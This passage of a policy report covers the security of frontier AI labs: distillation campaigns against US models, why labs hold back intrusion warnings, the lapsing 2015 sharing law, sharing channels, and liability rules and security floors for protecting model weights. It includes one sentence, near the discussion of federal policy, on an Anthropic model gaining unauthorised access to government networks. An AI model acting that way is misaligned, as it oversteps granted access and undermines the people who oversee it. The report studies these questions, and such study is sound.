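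The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, so the campaigns may not be state campaigns in the sense used for Aurora. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

Individual labs had already noticed parts of this activity. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of it earlier in the year. But according to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across several providers and platforms so that none of them would detect the whole operation. They also used resellers that removed information about who was asking. If a provider blocked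 one route, their systems automatically switched to another.

As in the earlier example, each lab therefore holds one fragment of the evidence needed to detect the whole campaign. An excellent team can find the false accounts at its own lab, but it can't see what the same company is doing on a competitor's model.

The advisory combines evidence about all four labs' models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory lists the models each company targeted, the abilities it wanted and how it got access. Warning signs include groups of accounts with similar payment details, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. The agencies matched most of the methods to ATLAS, an ATT&CK-like catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added four that it didn't cover. These patterns should stay useful for longer than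 a list of accounts, although the accused companies can also read the advisory and could adapt.

Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists three immediate actions for US AI companies:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers.
- Share intelligence, so that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers can connect activity that each sees separately.

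SecureWorld mentions looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage as a way to detect distillers. Labs might then give suspected distillers answers with shallower reasoning or a different style. The agencies advise labs not to tell suspected distillers about the change, because the distillers would switch to another route. The agencies want labs to inform legitimate safety researchers, but a lab could easily mistake an ordinary heavy user for a distiller and give that customer worse answers without saying so.

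The third action would address scattered evidence most directly, but it is the least developed. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would need. The advisory is a good example of pooled information reaching many companies, but it doesn't show that the labs can pool their own evidence quickly enough to stop a campaign.

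Speed matters because the labs can close an account but can't take back the answers it has received. The advisory came almost two years after the campaigns began. By then, according to the agencies, DeepSeek had used distilled data to train its R1 and V3 models, and Moonshot had used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. The agencies also say that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release, so a warning about which model a company is targeting could be out of date in a day.

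None of these accounts describes a 2025 or 2026 break-in at a frontier lab in which one lab's warning helped another. Such a case would be much better evidence for the best-shot claim than distillation is. Labs may have warned each other privately without outsiders learning of it. OpenAI, for example, didn't publicly disclose its 2023 forum breach.

### The campaigns that nobody detected

We know about Aurora, SolarWinds and the Microsoft email intrusion only because a victim noticed something and the news became public. The record omits campaigns that no one detected and those that victims discovered but kept quiet about. FireEye had no legal duty to report its breach. Senator Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, thought the SolarWinds operation might still have been running if FireEye hadn't investigated.

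This makes broad campaigns look more common than they are. Suppose states run 100 campaigns, half reaching 20 victims each and half reaching one. If each victim has an independent 5% chance of noticing, someone will detect about 64% of the broad campaigns but only 5% of the narrow ones. On average, 32 broad campaigns and two or three narrow ones become known, so broad campaigns make up about 93% of the known cases although they are half of the total.

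Broad campaigns are also the ones in which one victim's discovery can help many others, so the public record probably makes detection look more like a best-shot good than it is. The record may also make attackers seem easier to find than they are, because those who stayed hidden longest are least likely to appear in it.

The SolarWinds attackers exploited about 100 organisations, and one of them, FireEye, uncovered the operation. As a rough illustration of how much the number of victims matters, if each organisation had an independent 1% chance of uncovering the operation, the chance that at least one would do so was about 63%. With only five such organisations, it would have been about 5%.

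The 1% figure is only an illustration. Other victims may have noticed something odd without tracing it to its source, and a frontier lab should be better at detection than the average victim. But a state that attacks only a few labs faces far fewer potential detectors. If it attacked five labs, each would need about an 18% independent chance of detecting the campaign to give the same 63% chance that at least one would expose it.

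## Why do firms hold back what they detect, and have sharing laws changed that?

A lab has some reason to pay for the logs, software and analysts needed to catch intruders even if no one else benefits, because detection protects the lab itself. If the analysts find something, the lab must then decide whether to tell anyone. By then it has already paid for the discovery and can use it whether or not it warns others. A warning mostly helps competitors, while the downsides fall on the lab that sends it.

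A policy that helps labs detect intrusions may do little to make them share what they find, and vice versa. A grant for better monitoring won't make a lab's lawyers more willing to release the results, and protection from lawsuits won't give the lab money to hire analysts.

The cost of disclosure can also make a lab less willing to look for intruders. Suppose a monitoring system costs 1 and has a 30% chance of exposing an intruder, which would be worth 5 to the lab. The expected benefit is 1.5, so the lab buys the system. But if the lab must then announce the intrusion, and doing so costs it 3 in lost customers and legal trouble, exposing the intruder is worth only 2. The expected benefit falls to 0.6, less than the system costs, so the lab doesn't buy it. Compulsory reporting carries this risk, though a private warning to other labs should cost much less than a public announcement.

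### Reasons to keep an intrusion quiet

Customers and investors may think less of a lab that admits to a break-in than of one that never looked for intruders. Some may sue, and a warning the lab sent to its rivals could become evidence that it knew about a weakness or give regulators grounds to open an investigation. Experts consulted by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) called uncertainty about liability a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

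A lab may also worry about revealing trade secrets, because a useful description of an intrusion can show how the lab's network is built or which research the intruders wanted. Competition law makes companies in the same market wary of exchanging any information, and Gekker and colleagues add that contracts may restrict what a lab can share.

Finally, a lab that shares a warning can lose the source behind it. Its analysts may be secretly watching an intruder to learn more, or an informant may have tipped them off in confidence. If the warning leaks, the intruder may change methods or the informant may stop talking.

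Sharing groups can reward members that contribute by sending warnings only to them. This incentive is weakest for the lab that is best at detection. Suppose the best of five labs makes six useful discoveries a year and the other four make one each. Each discovery is worth 1 to every lab that receives it, and the finder loses 0.8 in staff time, legal advice and risk by sharing it.

Each of the four weaker labs receives nine discoveries and loses 0.8 by sharing, for a net gain of 8.2. The best lab receives four and loses 4.8 by sharing, so taking part leaves it 0.8 worse off. If it leaves, each weaker lab's net gain falls to 2.2.

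Legal protection could keep the best lab in the group. If it cuts the cost of sharing a discovery from 0.8 to 0.5, the lab's total cost falls to 3 and it comes out ahead by 1. The other labs could also pay it to stay. A fee of 0.3 from each would raise 1.2, more than the lab's original loss of 0.8. These payments matter more the closer detection is to a pure best-shot good, because the best detector then gets less from the others in return.

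### When sharing replaces a lab's own security

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled how sharing affects firms' security spending and found that each firm spends less. Security can still improve, because each firm learns from the others, but it can get worse if firms cut spending too far.

In the earlier example based on Varian's model, a lab with a cost of 2 per unit of effort chose an effort of 1.61 on its own, for an 80% chance of success. Now suppose there are two such labs, and half of each one's effort also protects the other through the warnings it sends. Each lab still wants total protection of 1.61 but gets part of it from its rival, so both settle at an effort of 1.07, because 1.07 plus half of 1.07 is 1.61.

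Sharing therefore cuts each lab's spending by a third and leaves security at 80%. The labs are better off, but a government that wanted better security would not get it. If the labs chose their efforts jointly, each would supply 1.34 and have an 87% chance of success.

The arrangement is also fragile, because a lab loses nothing if it stops sharing but still receives warnings. Even a small burden from sharing would therefore make it stop. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that firms will renege on sharing agreements unless they have an incentive to keep them.

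A warning doesn't always replace a lab's own work, though. A list of malicious addresses that software blocks automatically needs little from the lab that receives it. A description of how intruders hide stolen data is useful only to a lab with good logs and someone to search them, and it makes those logs and analysts more productive. If each unit of effort now does the work of 1.5, labs with different costs respond differently:

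| Cost per unit of effort | Effort without sharing | Effort with sharing | Chance of success without sharing | Chance of success with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.81 | 90% | 93% |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.34 | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 50% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 20% | 47% |

The labs with low costs save money, while the lab with the highest costs nearly doubles its effort, because security that was barely worth buying is now better value. Sharing of this kind would therefore most help the high-cost lab, which is where help matters most under the weakest-link argument.

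*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005), describes another way sharing can encourage spending on security. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to spend on security, how much to share and what to charge. Better security increases a firm's sales and eases the pressure to compete on price. Sharing and spending are "strategic complements", meaning more of one encourages more of the other. Sharing is also more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes.

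Frontier labs sell similar products, so this model suggests that they have a lot to gain from sharing. But that prediction depends on customers rewarding security. Customers may well leave a lab that leaks their data, but they have less reason to leave over stolen weights, which a state can copy without interrupting anyone's service. For weight theft, the spending cuts in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model seem the greater concern, at least where warnings replace the receiving lab's own security work.

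### What the 2015 sharing law permits and protects

The US Congress tried to make sharing less risky with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law lets companies share information about threats and defences with each other and with the federal government, and monitor their own systems or hire another company to do it. It also requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing what they know, in both classified and unclassified form.

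The law deals with most of the reasons for holding back, as summaries by the law firms Mayer Brown (2025) and WilmerHale show:

| Reason to hold back | What the law offers |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Protection from liability for sharing and monitoring, and no loss of legal privilege |
| Regulators | Limits on the government's use of shared information for enforcement |
| Trade secrets | Confidential treatment of proprietary information given to the government |
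| Competition law | An exemption for exchanging indicators and defensive measures |
| Reputation | Exemption from public disclosure laws, but no help if the news gets out another way |
| Loss of a source | No direct protection for a company |

To qualify for these protections, a company must be monitoring for a cybersecurity purpose and must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that the liability protection covers monitoring but not operating defensive measures, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as including protective actions. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the protection for proprietary information as applying to what companies give the government. Labs that warn each other directly would still need to agree on how to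 keep each other's secrets.

Sharing under the law is voluntary, and according to Mayer Brown, companies have no duty to act on what they receive. The law therefore mainly helps with the discovering lab's decision to warn another. It doesn't give the receiving lab logs to search or analysts to search them.

Labs might also want to pool fragments of evidence that look innocent on their own. The law's definition of an indicator includes anomalous patterns of communications that reveal malicious reconnaissance, so a record of odd connections might qualify. A list of unusual but probably innocent staff logins less clearly qualifies, especially since it contains personal information in the form of names.

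The law doesn't specifically mention AI. Its existing definitions should cover a state breaking into a lab's network, since that is an ordinary cybersecurity threat, but it's less clear whether they cover distillation through customer accounts. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Allison Mollenkamp, for Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that the law arguably covers much of what AI requires but should include definitions for things like distillation attacks.

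### The government's automated sharing programme

The federal cybersecurity agency CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out the law. A participant connects a server to its own security equipment and sends and receives indicators automatically. Participation is free and voluntary. Participants include federal agencies, companies, local governments, industry sharing groups and foreign partners.

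The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office reviews the programme every two years, published these totals in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
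| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 review attributed the fall in participation after 2020 partly to CISA's lack of any strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data, The Record reported. The volume of shared data fell because a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022. The partner stopped over unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

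The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied more than 4 million items to each of two collections, making up 83% of the one for federal agencies and 89% of the one for all participants. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2 million items.

If detection is a best-shot good, one organisation supplying most of the information isn't necessarily a problem, since everyone else can use it. But AIS lost more than 90% of its volume when one supplier left, and the earlier comparisons of vendors suggest that a single supplier sees only part of what attackers do.

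Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness, since many indicators expire quickly. DHS OIG (2022) reviewed 2019 and 2020, when participation was highest, and found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information.

For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those interviewed called AIS useful and effective, but participants who found the system useful were probably more likely to reply.

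AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is close to the price of the cheaper commercial subscriptions in Bouwman and colleagues' study. Adding participants would cost little, so the programme would look much better value with several hundred. In September 2024 CISA began developing a new strategy to recruit members and measure the quality of what they share, but a year later DHS OIG still considered its outreach inadequate.

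Other official findings are more favourable. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines reviews of seven departments and offices. The reviews found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, although barriers remained, and reported no known harm to privacy or civil liberties.

Companies can share through channels other than AIS and still have the law's protection. For example, a group of companies can exchange indicators among themselves and let their industry's sharing organisation pass them to the government. The decline of AIS therefore doesn't show that the law has failed. Homeland Security was already working on AIS before the law passed, so the programme's existence doesn't show that the law succeeded either. None of these evaluations compares the amount of sharing with the amount there would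 have been without the law.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and its expiry was a small test of how much companies depend on it. According to Bureaucracy Times, the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Companies could still share information during the lapses, but the law did not protect new activity, only information they had shared earlier.

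The Congressional Research Service had warned that threat information sharing between companies might collapse without the law. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more.

Daniel's members had already chosen to share and built the systems to do it, so they are the companies least likely to stop. Six weeks is also too short for many of them to rewrite their procedures, especially if they expected Congress to restore the law. The experience suggests that established groups can survive a brief lapse in the law, but it is much weaker evidence about competing AI labs that have yet to decide how much to tell each other.

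Congress has so far relied on short extensions. On November 12, 2025, it renewed the law through January 30, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A spending bill signed on February 3 extended it to September 30. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) welcomed that renewal but noted that repeated lapses and extensions make it hard for companies to plan. The next extension, approved on September 2, added only ten weeks, to December 11, 2026.

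A long-term extension has broad support. The Trump administration wants one without other changes, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill that would renew the law through 2035. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who insists on an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

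Paul is concerned about the past conduct of officials, including those at the agency CISA, which has little to do with threat indicators. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Peters has introduced two bills to extend the law through 2035. One would also have protected companies that shared information during the first lapse. Paul told Roll Call that he and Peters had discussed the amendment several times without making progress.

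Supporters of the law are trying to extend it through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version, with a ten-year extension, on July 22. The Senate's version, which failed a procedural vote on July 14, doesn't include an extension. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups wrote to the negotiators on November 1 asking them to keep the House provision. By late November, Congress had not extended the law past December 11.

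The business groups argue that AI makes fast sharing more urgent because it lets attackers find and exploit flaws quickly. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives an example from June 2026, when an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The assessment includes long-term legal protection for companies that share among its 16 policy options. Daniel would prefer a medium-term extension, which would give Congress time to update the law for AI.

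### Channels open to frontier labs

Labs could share information through several bodies, but most of these either handle something other than intrusion warnings or are not yet operating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the closest to a group of labs warning each other. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI.

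Gekker and colleagues credit the Forum with coordinating some of the leading companies, but they find gaps in who takes part, how deeply the Forum deals with security, and how regularly members exchange information they can use during an attack. An agreement to share doesn't show how often or how quickly members warn each other.

Other industries have information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which collect reports from members and send out warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI security ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, mainly to share information about AI threats across critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still proposed establishing an AI-focused center, which they want to serve both AI developers and the companies that use their models.

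They suggest the center could address the reasons for holding back by removing identifying details from reports, restricting the most sensitive information to certain members and making access depend on contributing. It would also need excellent security, since a state that broke in could learn which of its own campaigns the labs had detected.

In July 2026 the White House set up a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Its members share software flaws they have found, including those found by advanced AI systems, and try to avoid duplicating each other's work. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) says the group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House didn't name them.

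A lab reveals less about itself when it warns others of a software flaw than when it warns them that a state has broken in. If a lab's model finds a flaw in widely used server software, the lab can report it without revealing anything about its own security, and everyone who uses the software can fix it. But if the lab's analysts discover that a state has already used the flaw to get in, other labs also need to know when that happened, what the intruders did next and which passwords they took. The lab can't explain why other labs should look for intruders without admitting to a break-in.

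The July group therefore handles the kind of information that labs find easiest to share. Sharing it helps every lab that uses the same software prevent intrusions, but it is not evidence that labs will tell each other when intrusions occur.

President Trump announced a separate AI task force in October 2026. According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA, the agency that runs AIS, has no visible role in it.

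At a November 12 meeting, task force members discussed ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for AI developers on reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes these as possible approaches, not adopted rules or new legal protections. For now the task force is a policymaking forum, and no one has described it as a channel for warnings.

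Labs could also learn about state campaigns from classified briefings. The 2015 law requires agencies to have procedures for sharing classified information, and recipients need security clearances. CISA maintained 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, up from 1,819 the year before. Those totals don't show how many frontier lab staff, if any, held clearances. Gekker and colleagues list a way for the government to share classified threat intelligence with labs as one of the arrangements that still need to be built.

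| Channel | Status | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Signed in 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, among members |
| AI information sharing and analysis center | Planned in 2025, not established when Gekker and colleagues wrote | Would carry threats, incidents and lessons |
| White House coordination group | Set up in July 2026 | Software flaws |
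| White House task force | Meeting since autumn 2026 | Policy proposals |
| Classified briefings | Legal procedures exist, but labs' access is unclear | Government intelligence |

A classified briefing can also be hard to use. An analyst with a clearance may learn that a state is using a particular method but not be allowed to tell the colleagues who would search for it. The government can help by removing the details that reveal its source and releasing the rest, as the Treasury Department does for banks. That takes time, and a lab may need the removed details to decide how seriously to take the warning.

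### How experts rank information sharing

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness. Only one other priority, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, was in the top ten on both lists.

Two proposals for protecting model weights with special hardware ranked fourth and eighth in importance, but neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The cost-effectiveness score combines a priority's importance with how hard it would be to carry out and how much others are already doing about it. "Cost" includes the difficulty of coordinating organisations as well as money. A hard engineering project can therefore score badly even if it would work very well, so the rankings don't show that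 sharing protects weights better than hardware does.

The rankings come from a workshop with 14 participants, plus seven experts who judged difficulty. With a group that small, a few people could change the order. For example, if two of 14 people each raised their rating of a priority by two points on a scale of 1 to 5, the average would rise by almost 0.3. The ratings are also expert judgements about where progress would help, not measurements of how many intrusions a sharing body has stopped.

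Some of the paper's lead researchers had a financial interest in its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security for labs and governments. Two of them co-founded it and, according to the disclosure, hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

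RAND gave its independent reviewers the full list of these interests and asked them to look for bias. The disclosure identifies some recommendations as good for business, including security testing, audits, standards, public-private investment and controls on AI agents. Information sharing isn't one of them, so the conflict of interest is a weaker reason to doubt its ranking than to doubt the rankings of some other recommendations.

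## Which security duties should be mandatory, and for whom?

A law can force a lab to spend more on security, but whether that protects anyone else depends on how the labs' efforts combine. The strongest case is for making every lab protect its weights if a hostile state would benefit from stealing its model. There is also a good case for making those labs keep logs, report intrusions and search their systems after a warning. The case for making all of them run an excellent detection team is much weaker.

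### Why liability should depend on care

Making labs pay for the harm a theft causes can make them more careful. Under strict liability, a lab pays no matter how careful it was. Varian shows that this rule generally fails to produce the best level of effort for a weakest-link good.

In the earlier example, avoiding a theft is worth 10 to each of three labs, and a unit of effort costs them 1, 2 and 5. Suppose lab 3, which has the highest cost, must pay the other two 10 each after any theft. Labs 1 and 2 then get 10 whether or not a theft happens, so they have no reason to spend anything on security. Lab 3's spending is useless without theirs, so it spends nothing either. The chance of avoiding a theft falls to zero, from 50% in the best equilibrium without liability.

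Strict liability can work under the total-effort rule, where it is efficient for the lab with the lowest costs to do all the security work. If that lab is liable, it doesn't matter that the others stop trying.

If lab 3 instead paid a fine of 20 to the government, labs 1 and 2 would still bear their own losses and would have a reason to spend. But every common effort from 0 to 1.61 would be an equilibrium, and the labs would have no way to know which one to choose.

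Varian's solution is a due-care standard. A court decides how much care is enough, and a lab pays for the others' losses only if it fell short. Suppose the standard is 1.32, the best level for the three labs together. If lab 3 dropped to 0.69 while the others stayed at 1.32, it would save 3.1 in security spending but have a 50% chance of owing 20. Its payoff would fall from 0.7 to −8.5, so it meets the standard. Labs 1 and 2 get no compensation when everyone has met the standard, so they keep meeting it too. No lab exceeds the standard, because it can't raise the group's security alone.

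The standard also gives the labs a focal point, an obvious level that each can expect the others to choose. They need one because, as Varian notes, other equilibria remain. If all three labs are equally careless, for example, each might argue in court that the theft would have happened anyway. In the Vienna experiment, weakest-link groups did far better when they knew the threshold, which suggests that a clear number helps.

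But courts are badly placed to enforce such a standard when the thief is a state. Someone has to discover the theft, work out which lab the weights came from and put a value on the harm, which may be more than the lab can pay. An inspector can check a lab's security before anything is stolen. In the example, lab 3 gains 0.8 by dropping from 1.32 to 0.69. If inspectors would catch this one time in five, a fine of a little over 4 would deter it.

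### What a floor does to each lab

A security floor works like a due-care standard that a regulator enforces in advance. Different floors would give the three labs these payoffs:

| Floor | Chance of avoiding a theft | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best equilibrium, 0.69) | 50% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.32 | 73% | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| 1.61 | 80% | 6.4 | 4.8 | about 0 | 11.1 |
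| 2.01 | 87% | 6.7 | 4.6 | −1.4 | 9.9 |

A floor of 1.32 raises the three labs' total by about 2.0, even though lab 3 loses about 0.8. Any floor between 0.69 and about 2.1 leaves the labs better off in total than no floor, so the regulator doesn't have to find exactly the right level. Lab 3 does lose more as the floor rises.

Lab 3's loss is the main practical problem because it gives lab 3, the one lab that has to change, a reason to lobby against the floor, comply only on paper or leave. If it gives up frontier models, the other two can settle at 1.61 and their chance of avoiding a theft rises to 80%. If it moves to a country without a floor and goes back to 0.69, the chance falls to 50%, and labs 1 and 2 waste the 1.9 they spend above 0.69. Secret non-compliance has the same effect. A subsidy or payments from the other labs could make the floor acceptable to lab 3.

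Labs 1 and 2 have a reason to ask for too high a floor. Both would do better with a floor of 1.61 than with 1.32, but the higher floor would lower the total and eliminate lab 3's entire gain from security. A regulator should therefore be wary when well-protected companies ask for stricter rules.

Their request might still serve the public. If avoiding a theft is also worth 30 to people outside the labs, the best floor is 2.01. Lab 3 would have to spend 10.1 to meet that floor and would gain only 8.7, so it might close without help.

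Raising the requirement only for the lab with the strongest security achieves little, unless its model is so much more valuable than the others that a state would attack it anyway. The required level of security should therefore rise with a model's capabilities.

### Duties to log, report and respond

Under a pure best-shot rule, one good detection team is enough. In the three-lab example, lab 1's effort of 3.40 gave a 97% chance of success. A law requiring all three labs to supply 3.40 would raise the total cost from 3.4 to 27.2 and leave that chance unchanged. Detection at that level is worth 29.0 to the labs, so the law would use up almost all of the benefit. Experienced analysts are also scarce, and a lab that hires them to satisfy the law may take them from one that would use them better.

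But a state can avoid the best team and attack a lab that keeps so few records that warnings are of little use to it. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of noticing an intruder itself and an independent 50% chance of receiving a warning. If good logs let it find the intruder after 80% of warnings, its overall chance of detection is 52%. If poor logs let it do so after only 20% of warnings, the chance is 28%.

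A minimum duty could require labs to log every access to the weights and every login to the systems around them. A year would be a sensible minimum for keeping the logs, because FireEye's warning about SolarWinds came roughly nine months after the first infected update. Labs should also keep a separate copy that an intruder can't easily erase.

A duty to report addresses labs' reluctance to disclose what they find, but it could also discourage them from looking. The lab in the earlier example decided against a monitoring system because it would have had to announce any intrusion publicly. If it could report confidentially to an agency instead, at a cost of 0.5 rather than 3, the system's expected benefit would be 1.35, more than its cost of 1, and the lab would buy it. A logging duty also helps, because it stops labs from avoiding bad news by never collecting logs, though they could still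 neglect to read them.

Labs should have to report intrusions without waiting for proof of theft. A lab that removes a state's hackers before they reach the weights may know exactly what its rivals need to look for. The agency would have to remove the lab's name and quickly pass the indicators of the intrusion to other labs. Suppose the state starts copying a two-terabyte file from a second lab on the day the first lab discovers the intrusion. At one megabyte per second, the copying would take about 23 days. A warning after three days would leave the second lab about 20 days to interrupt it, and a warning after 15 days would leave about eight.

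The 2015 sharing law doesn't make companies act on what they receive. A duty to respond could require labs to search their records within a few days of an official warning and tell the agency what they found. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a lab has searched its records than whether it has fixed every weakness. The duty should apply only to warnings that the agency has verified, because false alarms would waste analysts' time at every lab at once.

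### What the law requires now

The EU, California and New York have laws that deal directly with protecting model weights and reporting their theft:

| Law | Required protection of weights | When a developer must report a theft | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | Enough to stop insiders and a small professional hacking group | Within five days of learning of it | Enforceable since August 2026 |
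| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework describes | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework describes | Within 72 hours, if the theft results in death or injury | In force from January 2027 |

Independent experts led the drafting of the EU code. Developers can follow it to comply with the AI Act or show that they comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's security rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a developer to specify which attackers it intends to stop, including outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

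The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with 100 times as many people and roughly 1,000 times as much money. Developers who follow the EU code must also consider "other expected threat actors", but each developer decides whether these include states.

The code is more specific about methods. Developers must keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can reach them and check the backgrounds of staff with access. They must also run intrusion detection software on all networks and devices and have a team to respond to its alerts, so the code already sets a minimum for detection. But its security measures set no period for keeping ordinary logs, even though its introduction warns that evidence may be lost or overwritten before a company realises that something serious has happened.

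The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires some AI companies to publish, and comply with, a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The fine is also small for a frontier lab. If violating its framework saves a lab $20 million a year, a single $1 million fine won't deter it, even if the lab is certain to be caught.

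New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), largely follows California's law. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version published by the Senate treated the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The final version does so only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a government secretly copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, neither New York's law nor California's would normally require the developer to report it.

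*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the law. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including plans for sharing information after an incident, so it might be able to narrow the gap.

The two state laws also do little to get a warning to other labs. Officials may pass incident reports to other government bodies but have no duty to tell competing developers. California must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, but annual summaries are far too slow to interrupt an intrusion.

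Federal policy is less settled. An executive order in June 2026 offered AI companies a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no power to block those models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must hire an external safety auditor by the end of the year but faces no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor who checks whether models behave safely won't necessarily test how well a lab protects the models' weights.

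The administration may also have made some incident reporting compulsory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes an October 9 order requiring all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, with no stated penalties. The order followed an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to government networks, so it is unclear whether the order covers a state breaking into a lab. Days later, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration hadn't published its framework for AI models, so even the list of covered models was uncertain.

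Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were then working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could work like Varian's standard, but only if someone defines how much security is enough.

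*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then any model a nation-state could steal today would probably be out of date.

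### Who falls outside these laws

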